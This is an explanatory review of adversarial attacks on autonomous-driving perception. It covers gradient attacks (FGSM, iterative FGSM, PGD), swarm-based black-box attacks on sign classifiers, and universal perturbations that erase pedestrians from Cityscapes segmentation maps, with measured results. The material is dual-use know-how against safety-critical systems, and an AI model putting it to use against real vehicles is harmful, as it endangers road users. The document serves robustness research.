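# Gradient-based and swarm-optimised attacks on traffic sign recognition and street-scene segmentation in autonomous driving

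## The two recognition tasks and the two ways of searching for an attack

Cars with automated driving functions use neural networks to interpret camera images. Traffic sign recognition means finding a sign in the image and naming its class. Semantic segmentation means assigning a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. An adversarial attack deliberately makes such a network fail by changing its input or the images it learns from. Researchers have published attacks on both tasks since about 2017.

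Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial change of the same size, so an attacker has to search for one. The attacker picks a measure of how badly the network performs and looks for the change that increases it most. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient, which shows how the measure responds to each pixel value, and follow it. Without the weights, an attacker can try many candidate changes, observe the outputs, and move the candidates towards those that did the most harm. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) is one way to do this.

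### What the networks take in and put out

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide a driving system into layers. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and other sensors collect raw data. Deep learning models in the perception layer use these data to identify what surrounds the car, and a decision layer uses the result to adjust speed and steering angle. Sign recognition and segmentation both belong to perception. An attack on either task therefore affects how the car drives only through the decision layer's response to the wrong output, so an experiment that measures only recognition errors doesn't show what the car would do.

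Deng and colleagues list locating the vehicle, detecting objects, marking lanes and reconstructing the map as functions that use segmentation. Sign recognition has a narrower use, but Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that attacks on it pose a special threat because only the camera can read a sign, so lidar and other sensors cannot correct an error. This is a little too strong for a car with a detailed map, because such maps also store signs, and a stored speed limit could contradict a misread one. It does hold for temporary signs at road works that no map contains yet.

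Many studies test only the naming step, in which a sign classifier takes a small cropped image of one sign, computes a score for each class, and chooses the class with the highest score. The usual test is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, compiled from about ten hours of daytime video on German roads. It holds 51,840 images in 43 classes, 12,630 of them for testing. Each physical sign contributes 30 images, from a small distant view to a large near one, and all 30 go into either the training set or the test set. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, classified the test set more accurately than the human participants did. Because these networks make so few errors on clean images, nearly all their errors on attacked images result from the attack.

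However, the benchmark doesn't test whether a classifier can find a sign, because people marked the position of every sign by hand. It also treats each image separately. In the result format of the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB Dataset*, each test image gets one class number. A car that drives past a sign records a sequence (between roughly 5 and 250 frames in the German recordings) and can compare the readings. Fooling a classifier on a single crop is therefore a weaker result than fooling a system that combines readings from several frames.

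For American signs, researchers use UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, which has 47 sign types and 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames. The signs measure between 6×6 and 167×168 pixels, and some of the images are in greyscale. Pavlitska and colleagues trace most later work on classifiers to two networks introduced in a 2017 attack paper, one for each dataset. LISA-CNN has only three convolutional layers and a final layer that produces the class scores. GTSRB-CNN adapts a somewhat larger network that processes the image at several scales. Both remained standard targets long after better classifiers existed, so attack papers are easy to compare with one another but are less useful for predicting how a newer recogniser would fare.

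A segmentation network has a much larger output than a traffic sign classifier. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as C·H·W numbers, for C colour channels, height H and width W. The network returns K scores for each of the H·W pixels, one per class, and the highest score gives that pixel's label. To ruin the whole output, an attacker has to change the labels of a great many pixels with one perturbation, because they all depend on the same input.

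Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded the standard street-scene data, described in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, while driving through 50 cities, mostly German. They drove in spring, summer and autumn and avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images in fine detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image, and sorted them into 30 classes, of which 19 occur often enough to count in the evaluation. These images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The organisers withhold the test labels, but researchers can compute their own scores for attacks on the validation images, as Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) did in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. A full image has 2048×1024 pixels, but Arnab and colleagues halved both sides because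 some of their models ran out of memory. Cityscapes results from different papers may therefore be based on images of different sizes.

### How to measure the damage

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that carry the right label. It is easy to read and, on street scenes, rather forgiving, because road and buildings fill most of the picture. The usual alternative starts from the intersection over union (IoU) of each class:

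IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For a given class, TP (true positives) is the number of its pixels that the network labelled correctly, FP (false positives) is the number of pixels from other classes that the network assigned to it, and FN (false negatives) is the number of its pixels that the network missed. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. On Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues sum each count over the whole test set before dividing, and they ignore pixels that the annotators marked as void.

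Suppose an image has 100 pixels and three classes, and an attack has erased the pedestrians:

| True class | Pixels | Labelled road | Labelled car | Labelled pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 15 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The network labels 92 of the 100 pixels correctly, so its pixel accuracy is 92%. Road has 80 true positives and 8 false positives, so its IoU is 80/88, or 0.91. The IoU is 12/15, or 0.80, for car and 0/5, or 0, for pedestrian. The mIoU is (0.91 + 0.80 + 0)/3, about 57%. If the network had also labelled the five pedestrian pixels correctly, pixel accuracy would have been 97% and the mIoU 92%, so missing them lowers pixel accuracy by 5 points and the mIoU by 35.

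Within a class, large objects affect the mIoU more than small ones because they cover more pixels, so a nearby pedestrian counts for more than a distant one. Cordts and colleagues therefore proposed an additional score that adjusts for each object's size, but the attack papers generally report the plain mIoU.

The baseline for judging a segmentation network under attack should also be roughly 10%, not zero. Cordts and colleagues reached that score by giving every pixel position its most frequent label in the training data, regardless of the test image, so a network that scores lower under attack does worse than a fixed template.

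Networks differ in accuracy on clean images, so Arnab and colleagues divide each network's IoU under attack by its IoU on clean images. A network that falls from 80% to 20% and one that falls from 60% to 15% both have a ratio of 25%. This ratio isolates the effect of the attack, but judging how well a network still segments the street scene also requires the absolute IoU.

The common measure for sign classifiers is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. Studies differ on whether to count inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. If a classifier misclassifies 50 of 1,000 clean images and 500 after the attack, including the original 50, counting every error gives 50%. Counting only the images that the attack turned from right to wrong gives 450 out of 950, or 47%. The gap is small on GTSRB because the clean error is small, but on a weak classifier,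 counting every error can considerably overstate the attack's success.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes the input at test time, after the model's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the trained model performs badly. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the training images but leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels against the images finds nothing wrong. Evasion requires access to the scene or the camera's data, while poisoning requires access to the training images much earlier, perhaps through a public dataset that a developer downloads.

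In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model and attacks a substitute in the hope that the result transfers. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, assume that the model returns a confidence score with each answer, which is a common assumption in black-box work. An attacker gets much less information from a product that reports only "speed limit 50".

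Attacks also differ in the error they aim for. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a particular wrong class, such as a speed limit for a stop sign. Targeted errors are harder to produce, but an attacker can exploit them more easily.

Most gradient-based papers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. An ordinary image stores each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255. A budget of 8 levels may therefore appear as ε = 8 or, when values are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, as 8/255 or 0.031. Arnab and colleagues tested budgets from 0.25 to 32 levels and call the perturbation conspicuous at the upper end. Even a budget of 0.25 levels produced errors in every model they evaluated. However, saving the image as an ordinary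 8-bit file would remove such a small change by rounding to whole levels, so this finding applies to an attacker who can give the network unrounded values.

That kind of access is a strong assumption for a car, whose images come from its own camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, were the first to check whether small perturbations still work after being captured by a camera. They printed attacked images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier, which still misclassified a large fraction of them. They also introduced the destruction rate, which measures how often printing and photographing undo an attack. Among images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, it is the share that the model classifies correctly again after this process.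 The test conditions were mild, since the phone pointed almost straight at the page, indoors, in normal light, and nothing moved.

### Following the gradient

Training and attacking use the same quantity. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the output of a network with weights θ is from the correct answer y on input x. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. A confident correct answer with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and at p = 0.1 the loss is 2.3. Training holds the images fixed and changes θ to lower the loss. An evasion attack holds θ fixed and changes x to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem in one line:

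find the δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y), with every component of δ between −ε and +ε

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved it approximately by treating the loss as a straight line near x. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i. For a small change,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

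Each term of the sum depends on one pixel value only, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best permitted δᵢ is +ε. If it is negative, the best is −ε. Only the sign of the slope matters, and the result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For three pixel values with slopes 0.3, −0.1 and 0.02 and a budget of 2, the perturbation is (+2, −2, +2), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.84. The third value contributes almost nothing, yet it moves as far as the first, since under this kind of budget an unused allowance on one pixel cannot go to another. (In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) there is also a variant, the fast gradient value method, that uses the slopes themselves instead of their signs.)

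The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values, which is why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn, so the effect grows with n even though the budget per pixel stays the same. If the slopes had an average size of one millionth per brightness level, moving all 6.3 million colour values of a Cityscapes image by one level, each in the right direction, would raise the loss by about 6.3. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

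On logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish handwritten threes from sevens, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99% with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the slope of the loss at x may not hold at a distance of ε, and a single large step can overshoot the region where the loss is high.

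Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method, which most later papers call I-FGSM, starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

with a step size α that they set to one brightness level. The clip puts any value that has left the interval from x − ε to x + ε back on its edge, and it does the same for values below 0 or above 255.

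If a pixel starts at 100, the budget is 2, the step is 1 and the slope is always positive, the first iteration moves the pixel to 101 and the second to 102. The third would move it to 103, but that exceeds the budget, so the clip returns it to 102. FGSM would reach 102 in one step. The two methods give different results when the slope changes sign between iterations. If the other pixels have changed enough after two iterations that darkening this one would now raise the loss, the third iteration moves it back to 101. A one-step method cannot make this correction.

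The attacker chooses how many iterations to run. Kurakin and colleagues used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, a rule of thumb that lets each value reach the edge of its interval with a moderate amount of computation. Arnab and colleagues adopted this rule and rounded up, which gives 3 iterations for ε = 2 and 10 for ε = 8. Nine years after Arnab's paper, Matyasko and colleagues run 300 iterations for every ε. An attack's reported strength depends on the number of iterations as well as on ε, so a network that withstood 10 iterations may fail under 300.

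Iteration did help against classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues tested both methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. FGSM roughly halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget, then gained little until the budget reached 32. The iterative method was more effective at budgets below 48, and it uses finer changes that leave the picture recognisable to people.

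The same method also works for targeted attacks. The attacker replaces y with the desired wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class and raises its probability. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often only made the network misclassify one breed of sled dog as another.

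Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form. Its update is the I-FGSM update, with the clip replaced by a projection, which returns a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. When the region is a budget per pixel, projection and clip are the same operation. The practical difference lies in the start: PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget and can begin again from another. (Nothing descends, incidentally. The name comes from minimising the negative of the loss.)

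Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much better solutions than PGD, and much of the field has since treated PGD as the standard test of robustness. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule out rare perturbations with a far higher loss.

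For segmentation the conjecture helps less than it seems to. The obvious loss there is the average cross-entropy over all pixels,

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ −log pᵢ

where N is the number of pixels and pᵢ the probability that the network gives to the true class of pixel i. A high average does not require many wrong pixels, since a minority with very small pᵢ can supply most of it, and several later attacks weight the pixels differently for that reason. PGD may come close to the highest loss and still leave much of the street scene correctly labelled.

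### Searching with a swarm

PSO needs no slopes. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, called particles, and scores each with a fitness function that the attacker can evaluate from the outside. Its inventors, Kennedy and Eberhart, meant it as a model of how flocks of birds look for food. Every particle has a position x, which is the candidate itself, and a velocity v. It remembers the best position it has visited, and all particles know the best position that any of them has found. In each round the velocity changes first and the position follows:

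v ← wv + c₁r₁(own best − x) + c₂r₂(group best − x)

x ← x + v

The first term carries over part of the old movement, and w is the inertia weight. The other two terms pull the particle towards its own best position and towards the group's. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pulls, while r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn anew each time so that the particles do not all follow the same track. (Some papers, that of Mosli and colleagues among them, attach c₁ to the group's best and c₂ to the particle's own, so a parameter setting copied from one paper to another may need swapping.)

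For a search with one unknown, let w = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5 and r₁ = r₂ = 0.5. A particle is at position 10 with velocity 2. Its own best position is 12 and the group's is 20. The inertia term is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, the pull towards its own best is 1.5 × 0.5 × (12 − 10) = 1.5, and the pull towards the group's best is 1.5 × 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 7.5. The new velocity is the sum of these terms, 10.4, so the new position is 10 + 10.4 = 20.4.

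The particle has gone slightly past the best known point and now tests a place that no particle had tried. Suppose the fitness there is no better and, for simplicity, the random numbers are the same as before. Then the next velocity is 7.28 − 6.3 − 0.3 = 0.68, and the particle almost stops, at 21.08. A swarm spreads widely early on and later settles around the best points it has found. Many versions strengthen this effect by steadily lowering w during the run. The swarm may still settle somewhere other than the best possible point.

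Mosli and colleagues turned PSO into an evasion attack. Each particle is a complete image that starts as the original with a random subset of its pixel values changed, and the update applies to every pixel value. For an untargeted attack, the fitness is the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer, minus a penalty that grows with the distance from the original image. Clipping keeps each value within a fixed bound, as in I-FGSM. They also changed the standard update so that the velocity sets only the direction in which each value moves, while a random number scales the step size.

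Because the fitness is a confidence score, it can show progress before the predicted class changes. If the model returned only its top class, all particles would have the same score until one happened to cross into another class, so for most of the search, neither each particle's best position nor the swarm's best position would be meaningful.

### Access and the number of unknowns

The choice between gradient-based and swarm-optimised attacks depends first on whether the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker who has them can use either method. Otherwise, the attacker cannot compute the exact gradient and must train or borrow a substitute model, estimate the gradient from queries, or search without a gradient.

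Attacks computed on a substitute network are weaker than attacks computed on the target itself. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist PGD and then tested them against both kinds of attack. Their digit classifier kept an accuracy of 89% under the strongest white-box attack and more than 95% under attacks transferred from other networks. On small photographs, the accuracies were 46% and 64%. An attacker who uses a substitute also learns only at the end whether the attack has transferred.

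Estimating the gradient avoids the substitute, but the cost grows with the image. The simplest way is to change one value slightly, query the model, observe the difference in the score and go on to the next value. One estimate takes a query for every value, plus one for the unchanged image. With the weights in hand, by contrast, backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients during training) yields all the slopes in a single pass backwards through the network, whether there are six of them or six million. The number of unknowns therefore matters enormously to one attacker and hardly at all to the other:

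| What the attacker may change | Unknowns | Queries for one estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The corners of a triangle | 3 × 2 = 6 | 7 |
| Smallest GTSRB image | 15 × 15 × 3 = 675 | 676 |
| Largest GTSRB image | 250 × 250 × 3 = 187,500 | 187,501 |
| Cityscapes image at half size | 1024 × 512 × 3 = 1,572,864 | 1,572,865 |
| Full Cityscapes image | 2048 × 1024 × 3 = 6,291,456 | 6,291,457 |

Sampling only some of the values reduces the number of queries, but according to Mosli and colleagues, the most effective earlier attack of this type still needed hundreds of thousands, enough for the model's owner to notice.

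The number of queries a swarm makes doesn't depend on the number of unknowns. Each particle makes one query per round, so 20 particles over 50 rounds make 1,000 queries. Each query returns one fitness value, and a thousand values are plenty to locate three corners in a plane but very few to determine millions of independent brightness changes. This limit is not sharp. Mosli and colleagues treated every pixel value as an unknown and still reached success rates of 99.6% on small photographs, 96.3% on handwritten digits and 82.0% on ImageNet pictures, with substantially fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks. However, they attacked classifiers, where only one answer has to change. A segmentation attack that must change most of two million labels has to determine far more from the same number of fitness values.

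This is why white-box gradients are usually used against segmentation and swarms against signs. If a black-box attacker can describe the change with a handful of numbers, such as the corners of a triangular shadow on a sign, the problem is small enough for PSO. But the attacker then has a much narrower choice of changes, and ε no longer describes them. Kurakin and colleagues drew the same contrast between their own attack, which could alter every pixel, but only slightly, and an attack on face recognition with printed spectacle frames, which could alter only a few pixels, but by a large amount. Because a success rate at ε = 8 and a success rate for shadows come from different sets of permitted changes, they can't be used to judge which attack is stronger.

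## The first iterative attacks on street-scene segmentation

In 2017 several research groups adapted the iterative gradient attack from classifiers to segmentation networks. The algorithm hardly changed, because averaging the loss over all pixels still gives the attacker a single number to raise or lower. Choosing a target became harder, because a targeted attack now needs a complete wrong segmentation map instead of one wrong class.

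### Choosing a false map

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, proposed two kinds of target. The static target is one fixed segmentation map that the attacker wants the network to return for every image. They intended it for surveillance cameras, where an attacker could save the network's map of a quiet shop and make the network repeat it during a burglary. In a moving car, a fixed map would soon stop matching the road. The dynamic target therefore keeps the network's own map of each image and changes only the class the attacker wants to hide, such as pedestrians.

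The attacker has to fill the gap left by the erased class. Each erased pixel takes the label of the nearest pixel outside that class, by straight-line distance. If a row of pixels is labelled road, person, person, person, person, pavement, the two left-hand person pixels become road and the two right-hand ones become pavement. The target then looks like the same street without the pedestrian.

Once the target map is fixed, the attack on a single image is targeted I-FGSM. Each step lowers the average cross-entropy between the network's output and the target map. Metzen and colleagues changed this loss in two ways, because a step that moves one pixel's prediction toward its target can move another's away.

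They first dealt with pixels that already have their target label. Raising such a pixel's probability from 0.8 to 0.9, say, still lowers the cross-entropy loss, but the step that does so may push a neighbour away from its target. They therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gives its target label a probability above 0.75.

They also weight the pixels to be erased by ω and the background pixels by 1 − ω, because pedestrians usually cover so little of a street scene that an unweighted average is nearly all background. With ω = 0.9999, one pedestrian pixel counts as much as 9,999 background pixels. If pedestrians cover 1% of the image, their pixels together outweigh the background by about 100 to 1.

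### One perturbation for every image

An attacker who must compute a new perturbation for each frame will struggle to keep up with a camera. Metzen and colleagues therefore looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image. In each iteration they add the current pattern Ξ to all m training images, average the m gradients, and step against the sign of the average:

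Ξ ← clip(Ξ − α · sign((1/m) · Σₖ ∇ₓJ(xₖ + Ξ, yₖ)))

Here J is the loss described above and yₖ is the target map for image k. The method needs no hand-labelled images, because the dynamic targets come from the network's own output.

The network under attack was FCN-8s, an early convolutional segmentation model with a mIoU of 64.8% on clean Cityscapes validation images at half size. Metzen and colleagues ran 60 iterations on training images, with a step of one brightness level, and then added the finished pattern to the validation images, which had played no part in the search:

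| Result on validation images | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static target: pixels that match the false map | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| Dynamic target: pedestrian pixels hidden | 34% | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| Dynamic target: background pixels preserved | 94% | 85% | 86% | 87% |

The static rates include pixels where the real and false scenes already matched. Most street images have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so much of the 61% at ε = 2 comes from this overlap. At ε = 10, the network returned nearly the same map of a street in Mönchengladbach for scenes unrelated to that street.

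The static pattern resembles the false scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When Metzen and colleagues gave the network the pattern alone, the output again looked much like the target. They suspect that the attack exploits the networks' useful ability to recognise objects at low contrast, which may make them respond more strongly to a faint structure than to the high-contrast scene behind it.

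For the dynamic target, the weight ω controls the trade-off between hiding pedestrians and preserving the background. Without it, the pattern hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background. With ω = 0.9999, it hid 92% and preserved 86% at ε = 10, as the table shows. A half-size image has 524,288 pixels, so losing 14% of the background means roughly 70,000 changed labels. Metzen and colleagues concede that the resulting map looks patchy and would probably make a person suspicious on close inspection. Perturbations computed separately for each image hid almost all the pedestrian pixels and preserved almost all the background.

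Part of the shortfall came from overfitting. A full-size pattern has as many unknowns as the image has values, about 1.6 million, and the search can fit them to peculiarities of the training images. On those images, the pattern hid all pedestrian pixels at ε = 10. To limit the overfitting, Metzen and colleagues optimised a 512×512-pixel tile and repeated it across the image, which halved the number of unknowns. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians in new images but disturbed the background more.

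The patterns also worked on CamVid, another set of driving images. The static pattern gave 78% of the pixels their labels from the false map, and the dynamic one hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels. Changing the network made much more difference. Metzen and colleagues added the static pattern made for FCN-8s to the input images of PSPNet, a more accurate model. PSPNet's IoU fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its output had only a 9.5% overlap with the false map. An attacker without a network's weights could therefore ruin its segmentation with a pattern made for another network, but could not choose the resulting map.

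Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs precise control over the digital image, and that nobody had shown a practical attack on a driving system. A later paper on defences, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2019), cites a possible route to such an attack. Li and colleagues had put a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which adds the same pattern to every image. But the sticker is far out of focus, so it can produce soft blotches but hardly the pixel-sized edges in the patterns for FCN-8s.

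### The same targets on a faster network

FCN-8s was already dated in 2017. In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) used both targets to attack ICNet, a small network built for speed. Their version processed 19 to 26 full-size Cityscapes images per second, depending on the graphics card, and had an mIoU of 67.3% on unattacked images. They call the static target the stationary segmentation mask method, because it suits only a stationary car, and the dynamic target the dynamic nearest neighbour method.

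Bär and colleagues tested the dynamic method with a separate perturbation for each image at ε = 10. It removed the pedestrians from the segmentation map in one example and the cars in another, and nearest-neighbour filling replaced them with a plausible street. They report that the other classes were completely preserved, which is a better result than the universal pattern achieved on FCN-8s. But this result comes from only two images, and they give no percentages of hidden or preserved pixels to compare with Metzen's.

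They measured the damage over the whole validation set with Arnab's ratio of attacked to clean IoU, which they call the mIoU ratio Q. They computed Q for single-step and iterative versions of the attack that targets each pixel's least likely class. Q fell as ε grew, and the single-step attack did more damage than the iterative one, a surprising result that Arnab and colleagues had also found.

Bär and colleagues also tried a universal pattern, because an attacker could not easily compute a new one for each image at 20 frames per second. They used Fast Feature Fool, a method by Mopuri and colleagues that requires the network's weights but no images. The attacker feeds the pattern alone into the network and adjusts it to make the activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) as large as possible. When added to a photograph, the pattern can swamp the activations that the scene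 produces. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also lists segmentation among the tasks on which the data-free method of Mopuri's group works. In all four of Bär and colleagues' examples, the pedestrians and cars disappeared, but the output no longer resembled a real street. A simple plausibility check might therefore catch this attack, although it would miss one that uses the dynamic target.

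### Making every pixel wrong

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, tried to make the network mislabel every pixel, without aiming for a particular output map. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation, pairs each class with a random wrong class. At each step, the attacker finds the pixels that the network still labels correctly and, for those pixels only, adds up the gradients that raise the wrong class's score and lower the right one's. The attacker scales the sum so that no value changes by more than half a brightness level, then adds it to the image. The attack stops when no pixel is labelled correctly or after 200 steps. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, it lowered one network's mIoU from 65.5% to 4.1%, taking 54 steps on average. Xie and colleagues set no fixed ε, but the finished perturbations had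 a root-mean-square size of only about 0.7 brightness levels per pixel. Shuffling a perturbation's rows and columns made it almost harmless.

### Comparing networks under the same attacks

Arnab and colleagues tested standard attacks on eight network architectures, using Pascal VOC, Cityscapes or both. The attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM and the versions of each that target the least likely class. Their iteration rule gives one step at budgets of ε = 0.25 and 0.5, 2 steps at ε = 1 and 36 at ε = 32. I-FGSM is therefore the same attack as FGSM at the two smallest of these budgets.

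Networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, were more robust than networks without them. On Pascal VOC, the segmentation model FCN8s had nearly the same clean IoU with a residual base network (ResNet, 68.8%) as with a plain one (VGG, 68.7%). FGSM at ε = 8 reduced the IoU to 32.0% with ResNet and 19.9% with VGG. The gap was smaller under I-FGSM, with 14.2% for ResNet and 10.0% for VGG.

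Network size mattered less. Mądry and colleagues had found that small classifiers were the most vulnerable, which would be a problem for the light networks that fit into a car. Arnab and colleagues did not see this on Cityscapes, where E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of weights, was often about as robust as DilatedNet, with 513 megabytes. PSPNet had the best clean IoU on Pascal VOC but was the most robust network in only 2 of the 32 combinations of attack and budget.

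The most robust model was usually Deeplab v2 in a version that reads each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident answer at each pixel. To find out why, Arnab and colleagues computed attacks at one scale and tested them at others. These are the IoU ratios on Pascal VOC for the iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 8:

| Scale at which the network reads the image | Attack computed at 50% | Attack computed at 100% | Attack computed on all three scales |
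|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0% | 96.9% | 20.0% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 15.5% | 16.8% |
| All three | 99.6% | 91.9% | 21.5% |

An attack computed at one scale was almost harmless at the other. Arnab and colleagues relate this to an experiment in which Lu and colleagues printed attacked traffic signs. A print made from a photograph taken at half a metre fooled a detector at that distance but not at one and a half metres.

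Processing the image at several scales protects a network much less when the attacker knows about it. The last column shows that one perturbation can work at every scale at once. The three-scale network then keeps 21.5% of its IoU, compared with 15.5% for the full-size version. Bär and colleagues chose ICNet partly because it also takes several scales as input. In Arnab's Cityscapes tests at ε = 8, ICNet kept 13% of its clean IoU under I-FGSM, the highest share of the six networks, but 8% under FGSM, the lowest.

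Arnab and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered the attacked image before the network processed it. The iterative attack at ε = 8 reduced the IoU of the three-scale Deeplab v2 from 73.9% to 15.5%. Random JPEG compression raised it to 47.7%, and random blurring raised it to 43.5%. They then used expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack that accounts for the alteration. At each step, the attacker applies several random versions of the alteration and follows the average of their gradients. JPEG compression has no usable gradient because it rounds values, so they computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. This attack reduced the IoU to 19.7% with compression and 18.4% with blurring.

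The attacker does have to guess the alteration correctly. A perturbation prepared for JPEG compression left an IoU of 50.0% when the defender converted the image to greyscale instead. Arnab and colleagues think this could be a problem for attacks on physical objects, which have to survive more changes of light and viewpoint than anyone can list.

### Conditional random fields and hidden gradients

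Many segmentation systems of the time ended in a conditional random field (CRF), an extra stage that favours giving the same label to pixels that are close together or similar in colour. CRF-RNN adds this stage to the network FCN8s as further layers. The CRF raised the IoU on clean Pascal VOC images from 68.7% to 72.8% and made FGSM and I-FGSM noticeably less effective.

Arnab and colleagues found that CRF-RNN's robustness rose with its confidence, not with stronger smoothing. They tested smoothing as an explanation, by changing the settings that control it, because adversarial perturbations resemble fine-grained noise and a CRF removes isolated labels. On average, CRF-RNN gave its chosen label a probability of 99.1%, compared with 95.2% for FCN8s.

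High confidence hinders the attack because of the shape of the loss. An untargeted attacker follows the gradient of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. The gradient with respect to that class's score has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.048 for p = 0.952 and 0.009 for p = 0.991. Shrinking every pixel's gradient by the same factor would not affect the attack, because FGSM uses only the sign of the total, but the gradients shrink most at the pixels where the network is most certain. The total then mainly reflects pixels that were already doubtful or wrong, and the attacker gets almost no guidance for the others. This effect is called gradient masking. The network is no harder to fool, but its gradient no longer leads the attacker to the perturbations that would fool it.

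Arnab and colleagues got round the CRF in two ways. First, they computed FGSM perturbations on FCN8s alone and applied them to CRF-RNN. These perturbations did more damage than those computed on CRF-RNN itself, which is a warning sign of masking because attacks computed on a substitute are normally weaker. Second, they targeted the least likely class at each pixel. Because the probability of that class is close to 0, the size of the slope is close to 1, and CRF-RNN then did hardly better than FCN8s. Both results held for Deeplab v2 with a CRF added after training.

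The CRF improved accuracy, which was a good reason to use it. But someone who tested it only with untargeted white-box attacks would have overestimated its robustness.

### One step against many

On Cityscapes, Arnab and colleagues ran into the result that Bär and colleagues later confirmed. These are absolute IoU scores in per cent:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 1 | I-FGSM, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 8 | I-FGSM, ε = 8 | FGSM, ε = 32 | I-FGSM, ε = 32 |
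|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Net | 53.4 | 31.0 | 22.6 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| ICNet | 56.5 | 35.5 | 30.9 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| FCN8s | 62.1 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| DilatedNet | 62.3 | 31.6 | 31.4 | 13.3 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| PSPNet | 74.4 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

The iterative attack did more damage than the single-step attack to every network at ε = 1, but at ε = 32 the single-step attack did more damage to all of them except FCN8s. On Pascal VOC, the iterative attack remained stronger at ε = 32, where I-FGSM reduced PSPNet to 2.8% and FGSM reduced it to 21.2%.

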